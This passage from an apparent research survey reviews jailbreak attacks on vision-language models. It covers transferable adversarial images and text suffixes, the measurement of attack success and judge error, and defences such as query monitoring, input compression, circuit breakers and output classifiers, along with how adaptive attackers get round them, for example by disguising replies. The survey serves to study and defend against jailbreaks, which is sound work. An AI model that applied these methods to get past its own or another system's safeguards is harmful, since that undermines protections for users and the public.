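The new objective rewards replies that are close in meaning to the target. At each position t of the reply, the attack averages the embeddings of all the tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by their probabilities. This average, μ_t, should point in the same direction as a mix of the embeddings e_j of the current and later target tokens:

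$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-\cos\big(\mu_t,\ \textstyle\sum_{j\ge t} w_{t,j}\,e_j\big)\Big), \qquad \mu_t = \sum_{v} p_t(v)\,E_v.$$

The weights w add up to 1 and favour target tokens similar to what the model is about to write. Suppose the target is the single token "Sure", with embedding (1, 0). The model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.1 and "Certainly", with embedding (0.9, 0.1), a probability of 0.9. The log-likelihood of "Sure" is only −2.3, although the model is certain to agree. The average embedding, weighted by probability, is (0.91, 0.09), which points in almost the same direction as "Sure", so the new loss is only 0.005.

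UltraBreak moves, rotates and resizes the image at random during the search and penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which removes patterns that depend on exact pixel values. The resulting images contained shapes resembling letters. Cui and colleagues think many models recognise these shapes because they have learned to read text in pictures.

UltraBreak also adds to each request a written instruction that pushes the model to comply. The table shows the separate effects of this instruction and of an image found on Qwen2-VL-7B (2024), measured on AdvBench requests.

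| Target model | No attack | Instruction alone | Instruction and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat (2023) | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6 (2024) | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B (2025) | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |

On LLaVA-1.6, nearly all of the effect came from the instruction. On the other three models, the image added 28 to 62 points, which is the best evidence so far that an image can transfer without any information from the target model. However, the experiment lacked a control that paired the same instruction with an ordinary picture. Across five open models, the full attack gained 46 points on AdvBench and 23 to 30 points on two collections of requests that models answer more readily.

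Tests that remove parts of UltraBreak help to reconcile the earlier findings. Averaged over the four models in the table, the instruction alone succeeded 25.5 per cent of the time. Adding an image optimised for meaning, but without the constraints, raised this to only 29.9 per cent, close to the near-total failure that Schaeffer and colleagues saw. An image optimised with the constraints and the usual exact-token target reached 40.2 per cent, and the full method reached 57.6 per cent. Ordinary optimised images may therefore transfer badly because of how the search works. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that a different optimisation might have changed their findings. Trying UltraBreak on the Prismatic models would test this explanation directly.

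The gains on commercial models were much smaller. Success rose from 26 to 39 per cent on GPT-4.1 nano, from 28 to 42 on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6 to 16 on Claude 3 Haiku. Judging by these percentages, each model was tested on about 50 requests. That is too few for any of the three gains to exceed its margin of error, though the average gain of 12 points probably does. All three are small models from 2024 and 2025, and Cui and colleagues left out the most harmful requests.

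### Jailbreak Connectivity: help from the target's replies

The newest result is the most impressive, but the attack also uses the most information. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Connectivity*, start with two images, x_1 and x_2, that both jailbreak the source model. They then search for a third image, x_c, that bends a path between them:

$$\phi(u) = (1-u)^2 x_1 + 2u(1-u)\,x_c + u^2 x_2, \qquad 0 \le u \le 1.$$

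The search adjusts x_c until images all along the path have low loss. On Qwen3-VL-8B (2025), all 21 images sampled from such a path worked, while 12 of 21 worked when sampled from a straight line between the same endpoints.

To make the images transfer, Zhang and colleagues train two small classifiers for each target model. One predicts whether the target will answer when given a particular image, and the other whether the answer will be harmful. The path search is then guided by these classifiers as well as the source model. Because the classifiers are trained on the target's replies, the search uses information from the target, which makes the method closer to a text-only attack with a substitute model than to pure transfer.

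With Qwen3-VL-8B as the source model, the attack succeeded on 70.0 per cent of requests to InternVL3.5-8B and 78.6 per cent to Gemma-3-12B, both from 2025. These are gains of 65 and 73 points over plain text requests, which succeeded about 5 per cent of the time on each. Removing either classifier lowered success on these two models to between 39 and 56 per cent. Removing the path lowered it further, but also cut success on the source model from 75 to 29 per cent, so the path seems to strengthen the attack in general.

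However, Zhang and colleagues also ran FORCE in the same paper. It receives no feedback from the targets, yet it reached 66.1 and 74.6 per cent, only four points behind their own method. Lin and colleagues had measured just 3 to 28 per cent for FORCE on Qwen2.5-VL with up to 100 images per request. The source model, requests and judge all differed between the two papers. If the new figures hold up, attacks transfer between recent open models of similar size much more easily than the earlier results suggest, even without feedback from the target.

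The attack also succeeded on 41.9 per cent of requests to GPT-5.6 and 47.1 per cent to Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from 2026. An attack that writes the request inside a picture succeeded on 17.3 and 19.7 per cent, respectively. Zhang and colleagues give no plain-text rate for these two models, so it is unknown how much the attack improves on sending the request as plain text. They also tested a universal image, which worked on 34 of 40 unseen requests to the source model and 22 of 40 to InternVL3.5.

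### Do text suffixes transfer better?

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, ran GCG on the same Prismatic family, where images had hardly transferred between models. They optimised each text suffix on two models and tested it on 14 others, without any image. Success ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, so some suffixes transferred fully where images had not. It was generally higher on models that shared a language model with the two used for optimisation.

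Their explanation is that text reaches every model in the same form, while each connector turns a picture into different vectors. Suppose two networks compute the same function but store their two internal numbers in opposite order, so that network A's output is its first number and network B's output is its second. Any change to the shared input affects both outputs equally, but adding (2, 0) to the internal numbers raises A's output by 2 and leaves B's unchanged. If the internal representations instead differ by a random rotation in H dimensions, the effect on B is typically 1/√H the size of the effect on A, and is equally likely to have the same or the opposite sign. With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1.6 per cent.

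Pixels are a shared input too, and adversarial pictures transfer between image classifiers, so this argument depends on what connectors do in practice. Gupta and colleagues compared the vectors that different models produced from the same 100 pictures and found no pair of models with similar vectors just after the connector. When they skipped the connector and optimised the vectors directly, the attack transferred to other language models. This agrees with the failure of transfer to the two-stage model. UltraBreak suggests that picture attacks can still transfer, since a search can favour patterns that different encoders represent similarly.

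Text transfer is unreliable as well. GCG became famous partly because suffixes found on open models also worked on commercial models of 2023, but Schaeffer and colleagues point to a later paper that disputes how general such suffixes are. In tests by Eddoubi and colleagues, suffixes from Llama-2 worked far less often on Vicuna than suffixes found on Vicuna itself. On Chen and colleagues' 168 requests, transferred GCG suffixes lowered the success rate on MiniGPT-4 by 4 points and raised it by 11 on both LLaVA-1.5 and INF-MLLM1. Zer0-Jack's transferred images produced much larger gains on the latter two models.

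## How attack success is measured

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which a judge counts the attack as successful. The judge may be a person, a language model or a list of refusal phrases. For n requests with up to K replies each, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the rate as

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,J(q_i, y_{i,t}) = 1 \text{ for some } t \le K\,\big],$$

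where y_{i,t} is the t-th reply to request q_i and J is 1 if the judge finds that reply harmful. The rate is a fraction of requests, not of replies, so an attack that draws one harmful reply in every hundred can still score 100 per cent.

Settings unrelated to the attack also affect the measured success rate. Park and colleagues took attack prompts already made for Llama-2-7B and changed only the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Telling the model to act as a conscientious person raised success from 2 to 58 per cent. With a different attack and model, a change of personality lowered it from 54 to 2 per cent. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found in *HarmBench* that the permitted length of the reply could shift success rates by up to 30 per cent when the judge was a list of phrases.

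### Refusal phrases, model judges and people

The simplest judge searches the reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts a success if it finds none. This refusal matching takes almost no computation, but it also counts nonsense and evasions as successes. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and translates the replies back. Its success rate across three open models was 96.0 per cent by refusal matching, but 2.7 per cent when a Qwen3 model scored how specific and convincing each reply was. They also reviewed 50 replies from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

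Model judges are usually better. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 examples. The experts agreed with one another about 95 per cent of the time.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless replies counted as harmful | Harmful replies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
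| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

These error rates depend on the replies as well as the judge. A third of the examples came from a collection of harmless questions, and refusal matching counts any normal answer as a success. Refusal matching did much better on 1,040 replies to GCG attacks in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026). It wrongly counted only 27 of 992 harmless replies as successes, because the other 965 contained a refusal phrase.

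Wan and colleagues gave the same GCG replies to eight judges and got success rates from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent, while a human annotator found 4.2 per cent for Llama-2 and 5.0 per cent for Llama-3. Llama-2 looked more vulnerable under the HarmBench classifier, and Llama-3 looked more vulnerable under OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged many refusals that mentioned bombs or other weapons. Another judge scored replies from 1 to 5, and its success rate was 4.6 per cent with a threshold of 3 but 1.3 per cent with a threshold of 5.

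A high rate of agreement can hide a poor judge when most replies have the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement p_o with the agreement p_e expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

In *MultiBreak* (2026), a test of multi-turn jailbreaks, Llama Guard agreed with people on 79.2 per cent of replies from Qwen3-8B. Its kappa was only 0.124, which implies that chance would have produced about 76 per cent agreement. On replies from Llama 3.1-8B, the same judge reached 92.6 per cent agreement and a kappa of 0.827.

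Judges that break the decision into parts may do better. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies. The most accurate, JADES, divides a request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It wrongly counted 5.8 per cent of failures as successes on one set and 3.9 per cent on the other. One set came from the paper that introduced JADES, but JADES also did best on the other.

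Human review is the usual standard, but reviewers also disagree. Two experts in *GuidedBench* (2025) gave the same label to 93.4 per cent of 700 replies, and three model judges' agreement with individual experts ranged from 88.5 to 97.1 per cent. Wan and colleagues point out that a reviewer who can tell whether code would work may not know whether a claim about an unfamiliar country is false.

### Checking a judge

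Researchers can check a judge by reviewing a random sample of its decisions. The supplement to *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models via Dissonance-Guided Suffix Optimization and Image–Phrase Injection*, a CVPR 2026 paper, reports such a check. A model judge scored replies from 1 to 5, and an attack counted as a success only if the reply scored 5 and had at least 80 characters. The researchers read 400 randomly chosen successes and found one that was nonsense. Seven others added a safety disclaimer after giving the harmful steps, and the researchers still counted these as successes.

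If the reviewers' standard was sound, a sample of this size suggests that at most about 1.4 per cent of the counted successes were false. The judge's threshold was so strict that it may also have rejected many real successes, but the audit cannot show how many because nobody reviewed the rejected replies.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels and found that they often performed close to chance on replies to five kinds of attack. The study included only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed the obvious refusals that judges handle well. Its accuracy figures therefore cannot be compared with the 90 per cent in *JailbreakBench*.

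The study is still worrying because published success rates count flagged replies, and people judged only 1,437 of its 6,642 flagged replies harmful, or 22 per cent. That percentage is calculated from the paper's counts, because the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies. In one comparison, Best-of-N fell from first place to last when each attack's success rate was multiplied by the share of its flagged replies that people confirmed as harmful. Hughes and colleagues avoided this problem in their own Best-of-N results by checking every flagged reply by hand.

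### How judge errors change a success rate

Suppose the true success rate with one try is α. If the judge catches a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly counts a share FPR of the failures, the expected measured rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

With GPT-4's error rates from the table, a true attack success rate of 5 per cent would be measured as about 14 per cent. False successes inflate the measured rate most when an attack rarely works, because there are more failures to misjudge.

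Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use this formula to show that a judge can make two equally vulnerable models look different even if it is equally accurate on both. In their example, both models have a true success rate of 50 per cent, and the judge is correct about 80 per cent of the time on each. The measured rates are 46 per cent and 60 per cent, because the judge tends to miss successes on the first model and count failures as successes on the second. The same distortion can affect a comparison of two attacks on one model, for instance if one attack produces more garbled replies.

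As with Best-of-N, extra tries produce more false successes. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), the same replies had a measured per-reply success rate of 4.4, 0.3 or 0.12 per cent, depending on how they were judged. On the 20 hardest requests, one judge flagged about 1.4 per cent of replies as successes, nearly all wrongly. At that rate, a request that never succeeds has a 76 per cent chance of counting as a success within 100 tries.

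### The requests

**AdvBench** is a collection of 520 harmful requests that Zou and colleagues released with GCG in 2023. It remains very widely used. It contains many near-duplicates, so Nguyen and colleagues used a subset of 50 that earlier researchers had selected to remove them. Near-duplicates also make a universal attack look more general than it is if one copy is in the training set and another in the test set. Many of the requests ask mostly for information that is easy to find. In a check by Mazeika and colleagues, one researcher searched Google for answers to 20 of them, spending ten minutes on each, and found answers to half.

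**HarmBench.** Mazeika and colleagues wrote 510 requests, 110 of which include an image. Another 100 come with background text, and when the researchers sampled 20 of these, they could not answer any with a web search. HarmBench counts a clear attempt to comply as a success even if, say, the model writes code that would not run. This separates a model's willingness to help from its ability, but a success may not be useful to an attacker.

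JailbreakBench, by Chao and colleagues, contains 100 distinct harmful requests that a text reply could fulfil, 55 of them new. It pairs each with a harmless request on the same topic to detect models that refuse too much. Llama-2 refused more than 60 per cent of the harmless requests. The benchmark has no images.

**MM-SafetyBench** pairs 1,719 requests with images across 13 topics. Some of the requests are benign or ambiguous, and the CVPR 2026 supplement describes a model-based filter that kept only 1,130. It kept all 97 about illegal activity but just 31 of 167 about financial advice. The subset that Chen and colleagues used for Zer0-Jack also contains benign or ambiguous requests, which may explain why 44 per cent of it counted as successful against MiniGPT-4 without an attack.

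A high success rate without an attack may mean that the model is unsafe or that the requests are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined another benchmark whose "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that an answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the benchmark's ten requests about political activity.

### Tries and baselines

Suppose an attack has a 30 per cent chance of success on every request each time an attacker tries it. With five independent tries, the chance of at least one success is

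$$1 - (1-0.3)^5 = 1 - 0.168 = 0.832.$$

Two papers could truthfully report success rates of 30 per cent and 83 per cent for the same attack if one allows a single try per request and the other counts a success in any of five. Those figures assume that every request has an independent 30 per cent chance of success on each try. As with Best-of-N, the increase is smaller when requests differ in difficulty. If half the requests succeed 50 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent, the rate for one try is still 30 per cent, but the rate for five is about 69 per cent. If 30 per cent of requests always succeed and the rest never do, more tries don't raise the rate.

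Chouldechova and colleagues found an unequal comparison in the 2023 paper on Generation Exploitation, a method that varies how the model samples its replies. The paper reported a success rate of 89 per cent on Llama 2 13B, against 31 per cent for GCG, but Generation Exploitation had 392 replies to choose from for each request and GCG had one. With 392 replies, a request with a 1 per cent chance of success per reply would succeed at least once about 98 per cent of the time.

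An attack that gets many tries should therefore be compared with the plain request given the same number of tries. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each of 160 plain requests from Llama 2 7B at a high temperature, 83 per cent of the requests succeeded. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88 per cent on the same requests, though with a different judge. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 replies per plain request from Llama 2 at an ordinary temperature. The success rate was 100 per cent by refusal matching, 50 per cent according to the Qwen3 judge and roughly 42 per cent by their own informal reading. Repeated sampling thus produced some real failures of the safety training, but refusal matching, the weakest of the three measures, overstated their number by about a factor of two.

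Researchers testing an image attack should also try an ordinary picture and random noise, as Chen and colleagues did for Zer0-Jack.

### Queries, computation and hours

Changing the attacks' budgets can reverse their ranking. In one test on Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues found that a rewriting attack beat a fictional-scenario attack by 64 to 32 per cent. When they cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one and gave the fictional-scenario attack five replies instead of one, the fictional-scenario attack won by 66 to 16 per cent.

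Counting queries does not put attacks on an equal footing either. On Vicuna, Chao and colleagues recorded these averages per request:

| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 69% | 34 | 12,000 |
| GCG | 80% | 256,000 | 17 million |
| Hand-written prompt with random search | 89% | 2 | 3,000 |

GCG used about 7,500 times as many queries as PAIR but only about 1,400 times as many tokens, because its queries are short. The count of two queries for random search excludes the work of writing the prompt and finding a good starting string. Counts of queries to the target also exclude any calls an attack makes to a second language model and any backpropagation it runs.

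An attack's query count, computation, memory use and running time each matter for different reasons. Query count matters to an attacker who pays per request or risks being blocked, while computation matters to one who runs the model locally. Running time shows whether an attack is practical, but it depends on the hardware. ZO-SPSA, for example, uses little memory but takes a long time to run, so reporting only one of these figures would be misleading.

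### Sampling error

With few requests, chance alone can move a success rate a long way. The Wilson interval, which Wan and colleagues use, gives a range of plausible true rates for an observed rate p̂ on n requests:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}},$$

where z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence.

| Requests | Observed 0% | Observed 50% | Observed 95% |
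|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0–9% | 35–65% | 84–99% |
| 100 | 0–4% | 40–60% | 89–98% |
| 520 | 0–1% | 46–54% | 93–97% |

An attack that fails on all 40 requests in a test might still work on one request in twelve. The intervals assume that the requests are independent, so near-duplicates make the real uncertainty larger. Trying each of 40 requests ten times still gives a sample of 40 requests, not 400.

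When two attacks are tested on the same requests, their total successes don't show which requests each attack succeeded on. Suppose attack A succeeds on 70 of 100 requests and attack B on 60. If A succeeds on every request where B does, their results differ on ten requests, all of them successes for A, and a split that one-sided would arise by chance only about 0.2 per cent of the time. If A alone succeeds on 30 requests and B alone on 20, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 20 per cent of the time. Readers can distinguish these cases only if the paper publishes the result for each request.

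### Can success rates from different papers be compared?

GCG on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model shows how far published rates for one attack on one model can differ.

| Source | Requests | Judge | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chao and colleagues | 100 from JailbreakBench | Llama-3-70B | 3% |
| Wan and colleagues | 520 from AdvBench | one person | 4.2% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 50 from AdvBench | Qwen3-30B | 18% |
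| Mazeika and colleagues | HarmBench | mainly a trained classifier | 31.8% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 50 from AdvBench | refusal phrases | 34% |

In their work on shallow safety training, Qi, Panda and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 65.6 per cent on AdvBench. Chao and colleagues attribute their low figure to harder requests and a stricter judge. The settings of the search and the model also differed, so it is impossible to determine from the published numbers how much each difference contributed to the gap.

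Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison of success rates supports a conclusion only if two conditions hold. First, the rates must estimate comparable quantities. They liken breaking this condition to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, a problem that a larger trial would not fix. Second, the measurements must reflect those quantities, which requires suitable requests and a judge whose errors do not favour one side.

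The first condition often fails because many papers don't define harm. Of 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition and 23 gave none. Most of the others took theirs from earlier work or left it to the judge. Some definitions count any reply that attempts the task, while others require a reply that could plausibly cause harm. Niu and colleagues' looser count even includes replies that rephrase the request.

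This criticism applies to rankings and percentages. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red teaming can also just aim to show that a failure is possible, and one confirmed harmful reply is enough for that.

### Comparing attacks with different access

When attacks have different access to the model, a gap in their success rates does not show which search is better, as with Zer0-Jack's lead over PAIR. A sound study would run all the attacks on the same model and the same unseen requests, state exactly what each attacker could see, and compare attacks within each level of access.

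| Attacker's access | Image attack | Comparison that isolates its contribution |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | exact gradients | GCG on the same model, with equal tuning |
| Probability | zeroth-order estimation | random search over text, using the same probabilities |
| Text-only | repeated changes to a picture | the plain request, repeated as often |
| Text-only, with a substitute model | transferred image | an ordinary picture, and a text suffix from the same substitute |

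For each attack, the study would plot success against the number of tries. It would also report the queries, computation and hours used, including those used in failed searches and any preparation. People who don't know which attack produced a reply would check samples of the successes and failures.

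## Defences against each kind of search

A defender can intervene while the attacker is sending search queries, when the finished input reaches the model, while the model computes its answer, or just before the answer reaches the user. The stage they choose determines which attacks the defence can stop. Monitoring queries, for example, does nothing against an image that the attacker found using their own copy of a model. An attacker who runs a downloaded model can also switch off any separate filter, which leaves only the safeguards trained into the weights.

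### Detecting similar queries

Zeroth-order estimation sends pairs of almost identical images, and random search sends strings that differ by a few tokens. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed that a service keep a history of queries and look for sequences that seem to be building an adversarial example. In the usual design, which *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes, the service converts each query x into a compact summary H(x) and flags the query if

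$$\min_{z \in S} d\big(H(x), H(z)\big) < \tau,$$

where S is the set of stored queries, d a measure of distance and τ a threshold. If the summaries are single numbers and τ is 0.05, a new query at 0.41 is too close to a stored one at 0.40, while an unrelated photograph at 0.90 passes.

Blacklight, which detects attacks by looking for similar queries, cut the success rate of leading black-box attacks on image classifiers to as low as 0 per cent. But *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) found such defences highly vulnerable to attackers who learn how the service measures similarity and then make their queries different enough to avoid detection. Harmless queries can also look alike and cause false alarms, as *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) points out. This could be a bigger problem for a chat assistant than for a classifier, because people often ask several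 questions about one photograph.

Rate limits slow a search even when the defender has not detected it. At 100 queries an hour, the roughly 5,400 evaluations that Zer0-Jack seems to need would take 54 hours per image. Rate limits hinder Best-of-N less. On the Claude and GPT models that Hughes and colleagues attacked with text, 53 to 71 per cent of the successes within 10,000 attempts came in the first 100, though their estimation method inflates success at small N. Withholding output probabilities does not hinder Best-of-N, because it does not use them.

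### Altering the input

JPEG compression divides a picture into small blocks, represents each as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, and rounds off the fine ones most heavily. People barely notice the lost detail, but a jailbreak image may depend on it. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) tested two image attacks on Qwen-VL with JailbreakBench requests and altered the finished images before passing them to the model.

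| Alteration | Success, baseline attack | Success, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 92% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 5% | 6% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 6% | 6% |
| Slight blur | 8% | 9% |
| Shrinking to 90% | 7% | 10% |
| Mild random noise | 67% | 91% |
| Stronger random noise | 5% | 19% |

Light compression worked as well as heavy compression. Some of the attacks that still succeeded may have used requests that Qwen-VL would answer even without an attack. Mild noise had no effect, probably because random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out, whereas compression systematically removes fine patterns.

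JPEG compression gave weaker protection in *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), which tested attacks built to transfer between models, although these were not jailbreaks. It reduced average success only from 43 to 29 per cent. DiffPure, the best of four methods, reduced it to 26 per cent by adding noise to each picture and then restoring it with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. Attacks that transfer may rely less on exact pixel values, which would explain why they survive compression better.

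Restoring the picture can leave some noise behind, and noise alone can weaken a model's refusals. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines restoration with extra safety training on noisy pictures. A diffusion model turns the adversarial pattern into something close to ordinary random noise, which the vision-language model has been trained to withstand.

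Altering the input does not block any requests, but it can blur small print or other details that an honest user needs. It works best against an attacker who did not expect it. UltraBreak already moves and resizes its images during the search. The audio attack that included room echoes in its search succeeded where sounds found without them had failed. An attacker could also include compression in the search.

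### Training on internal representations

Circuit breakers change what happens inside the model when it starts to produce harmful text. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, train a model on a set of harmful examples s and a set of ordinary ones r. If h₀ is the original model's internal representation of an example and h the new model's, the loss is

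$$\mathcal{L} = c_s \max\big(0, \cos(h_0(s), h(s))\big) + c_r\,\|h_0(r) - h(r)\|_2.$$

The first term turns the representation of harmful text until it is at right angles to the original, and the second keeps all other representations as they were. Suppose the original vector for a harmful sentence is (1, 0). A new vector of (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.6 with the original, so training continues to turn it. At (0, 1) the cosine is zero and the first term has no further effect. A model whose representations have moved this far can no longer continue the harmful reply coherently.

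Circuit-breaker training concerns the model's reply, so it should work however the attacker obtained that reply. Zou and colleagues tested it on LLaVA-NeXT with exact-gradient image attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 32/255. Circuit breakers cut compliance with 133 harmful requests by 84 per cent, and scores on two tests of general ability stayed within 0.5 per cent of the original. Rando and colleagues trained circuit breakers for Chameleon on text alone, then searched for new images and suffixes against the protected model.

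| Model and attack | Without circuit breakers | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B, image, token-mix approximation | 71.3% | 0% |
| Chameleon-7B, image, embedding approximation | 70.0% | 3.8% |
| Chameleon-7B, GCG | 63.8% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, GCG | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, prefilled reply | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, Best-of-N with text, 10,000 attempts | 94% (on Llama 3.1 8B) | 52% |

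The protected Chameleon often produced gibberish, which the judges sometimes misclassified as a successful jailbreak. Rando and colleagues therefore did not count replies with more than 15 special characters as successes. Under GCG, at least half of the replies were neither refusals nor successes. Universal images succeeded slightly more often than the images in the table, on up to 8 of 80 requests (10 per cent).

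The last row, from Hughes and colleagues, is consistent with the others. If every request had the same chance of success on each independent attempt, a chance of about one in 13,600 would produce a 52 per cent success rate after 10,000 attempts. A defence can therefore stop nearly every individual attempt and still fail on about half the requests when the attacker can make thousands of attempts.

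Circuit breakers also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats, the refusal rate rose from 2.0 to 3.4 per cent for Mistral and from 2.2 to 6.2 per cent for Llama-3. Zou and colleagues also tested a gentler version, in which a small classifier reads the model's internal representations and stops the reply when it detects harm. On Llama-3, five kinds of attack succeeded on average 6.8 per cent of the time with the better classifier and 3.1 per cent with circuit breakers, at the same rate of false refusals. The attacker in that test did not know about the classifier.

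### Attackers who know the defence

The protection that a defence D offers depends on the best attack against it:

$$R(D) = \max_{A}\ \mathrm{ASR}(A, D).$$

Testing a defence D against one fixed attack A₀ measures only ASR(A₀, D), which can be far below R(D). This limitation matters most when the attack is older than the defence, because the designers may have chosen or trained the defence to stop it. A real attacker can study the defence and change the objective, the search or the kind of input.

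In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with adapted attacks. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Against circuit breakers, the researchers trained a language model by reinforcement learning to propose better prompts, and it reached a 100 per cent attack success rate on HarmBench. An earlier outside test, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024), had suggested that the original evaluation overestimated how well circuit breakers work. The success of the GCG variant that rewards whole replies suggested the same.

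Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computation to test whether each defence could be broken, so their results do not show how much more computation a defence forces an attacker to use. A failed automated attack also does not prove that a defence is safe. On a selected set of scenarios, their automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the more than 500 participants in a competition collectively broke every scenario.

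### Classifiers on outputs

A classifier that reads the reply can block the same harmful instructions whether a suffix, a picture or a hundred repeated requests produced them, because it does not need to recognise the attack. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) trains one classifier for inputs and another for outputs, using synthetic examples based on written rules about what to allow. The output classifier checks the reply as the model writes it and counters several kinds of jailbreak, including GCG.

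An attacker can respond by getting the model to disguise its reply, for instance by replacing dangerous terms with innocent ones. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that some disguised replies made sense only alongside the request, so they switched to an exchange classifier that reads both. Disguises can also make the answers worse. Under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the reply, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a graduate-level science test fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent in one case and 49 per cent in the other.

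A jailbreak image optimised for an affirmative reply would probably make the model produce text that such a classifier can read. To get past the classifier, the image would also have to make the model disguise its answer. This may be possible, since images can imitate written instructions, but it is harder to optimise for than an affirmative opening.

Cunningham and colleagues reduce computation by first screening every exchange with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Only suspicious exchanges, about 5.5 per cent, go to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. Paid testers tried to find one method that would get the model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A flaw counted as high-risk if it led the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded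 model's answers.

| System | High-risk flaws | Test queries | Real traffic flagged | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

In about 1,700 hours of testing, testers found one high-risk flaw in the final system, but no method that made it answer all eight questions in that much detail. The system flagged one request in 2,000, including any that deserved refusal. The saving in computation is clear, but the gain in safety over the oldest system is less certain. At that system's rate of 13 flaws in 695,000 queries, testers would have found at most one flaw in 198,000 queries about 12 per cent of the time. The tests also covered only one family of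 dangerous requests.

According to the UK AI Security Institute, an automated attack has found universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers, but it set off many flags during the search. Those flags give defenders a reason to monitor groups of queries as well as single exchanges.

### Combining defences

A second filter adds less protection when it misses the same attacks as the first. If one filter misses 20 per cent of attacks and another misses 10 per cent, together they miss 2 per cent if their errors are independent, but 10 per cent if the second misses only attacks that the first also misses. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested combinations of 15 defences against 19 text attacks. Llama Guard and a similar model, WildGuard, reduced attack success by 67.0 and 70.8 per cent when each was used alone as an output filter. Together they reduced it by 83.7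 per cent, compared with the roughly 90 per cent expected if their errors were independent, so they probably share some weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues found less overlap between the errors of their probe and an external classifier than between those of two external classifiers, which favours combining different kinds of defence.

Luo and Han recommend three combinations, which they selected on older models and then tested on two small 2026 models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The table gives the range across these two models.

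| Combination | Reduction on older models | Reduction on newer models | False refusals on newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filters, rewriting of the request, output filters | 97.4% | 96.3–100% | 7.6–8.0% |
| Input and output filters | 94.6% | 92.3–96.1% | 7.2–8.0% |
| Two input filters | 86.7% | 84.8–90.4% | 1.2% |

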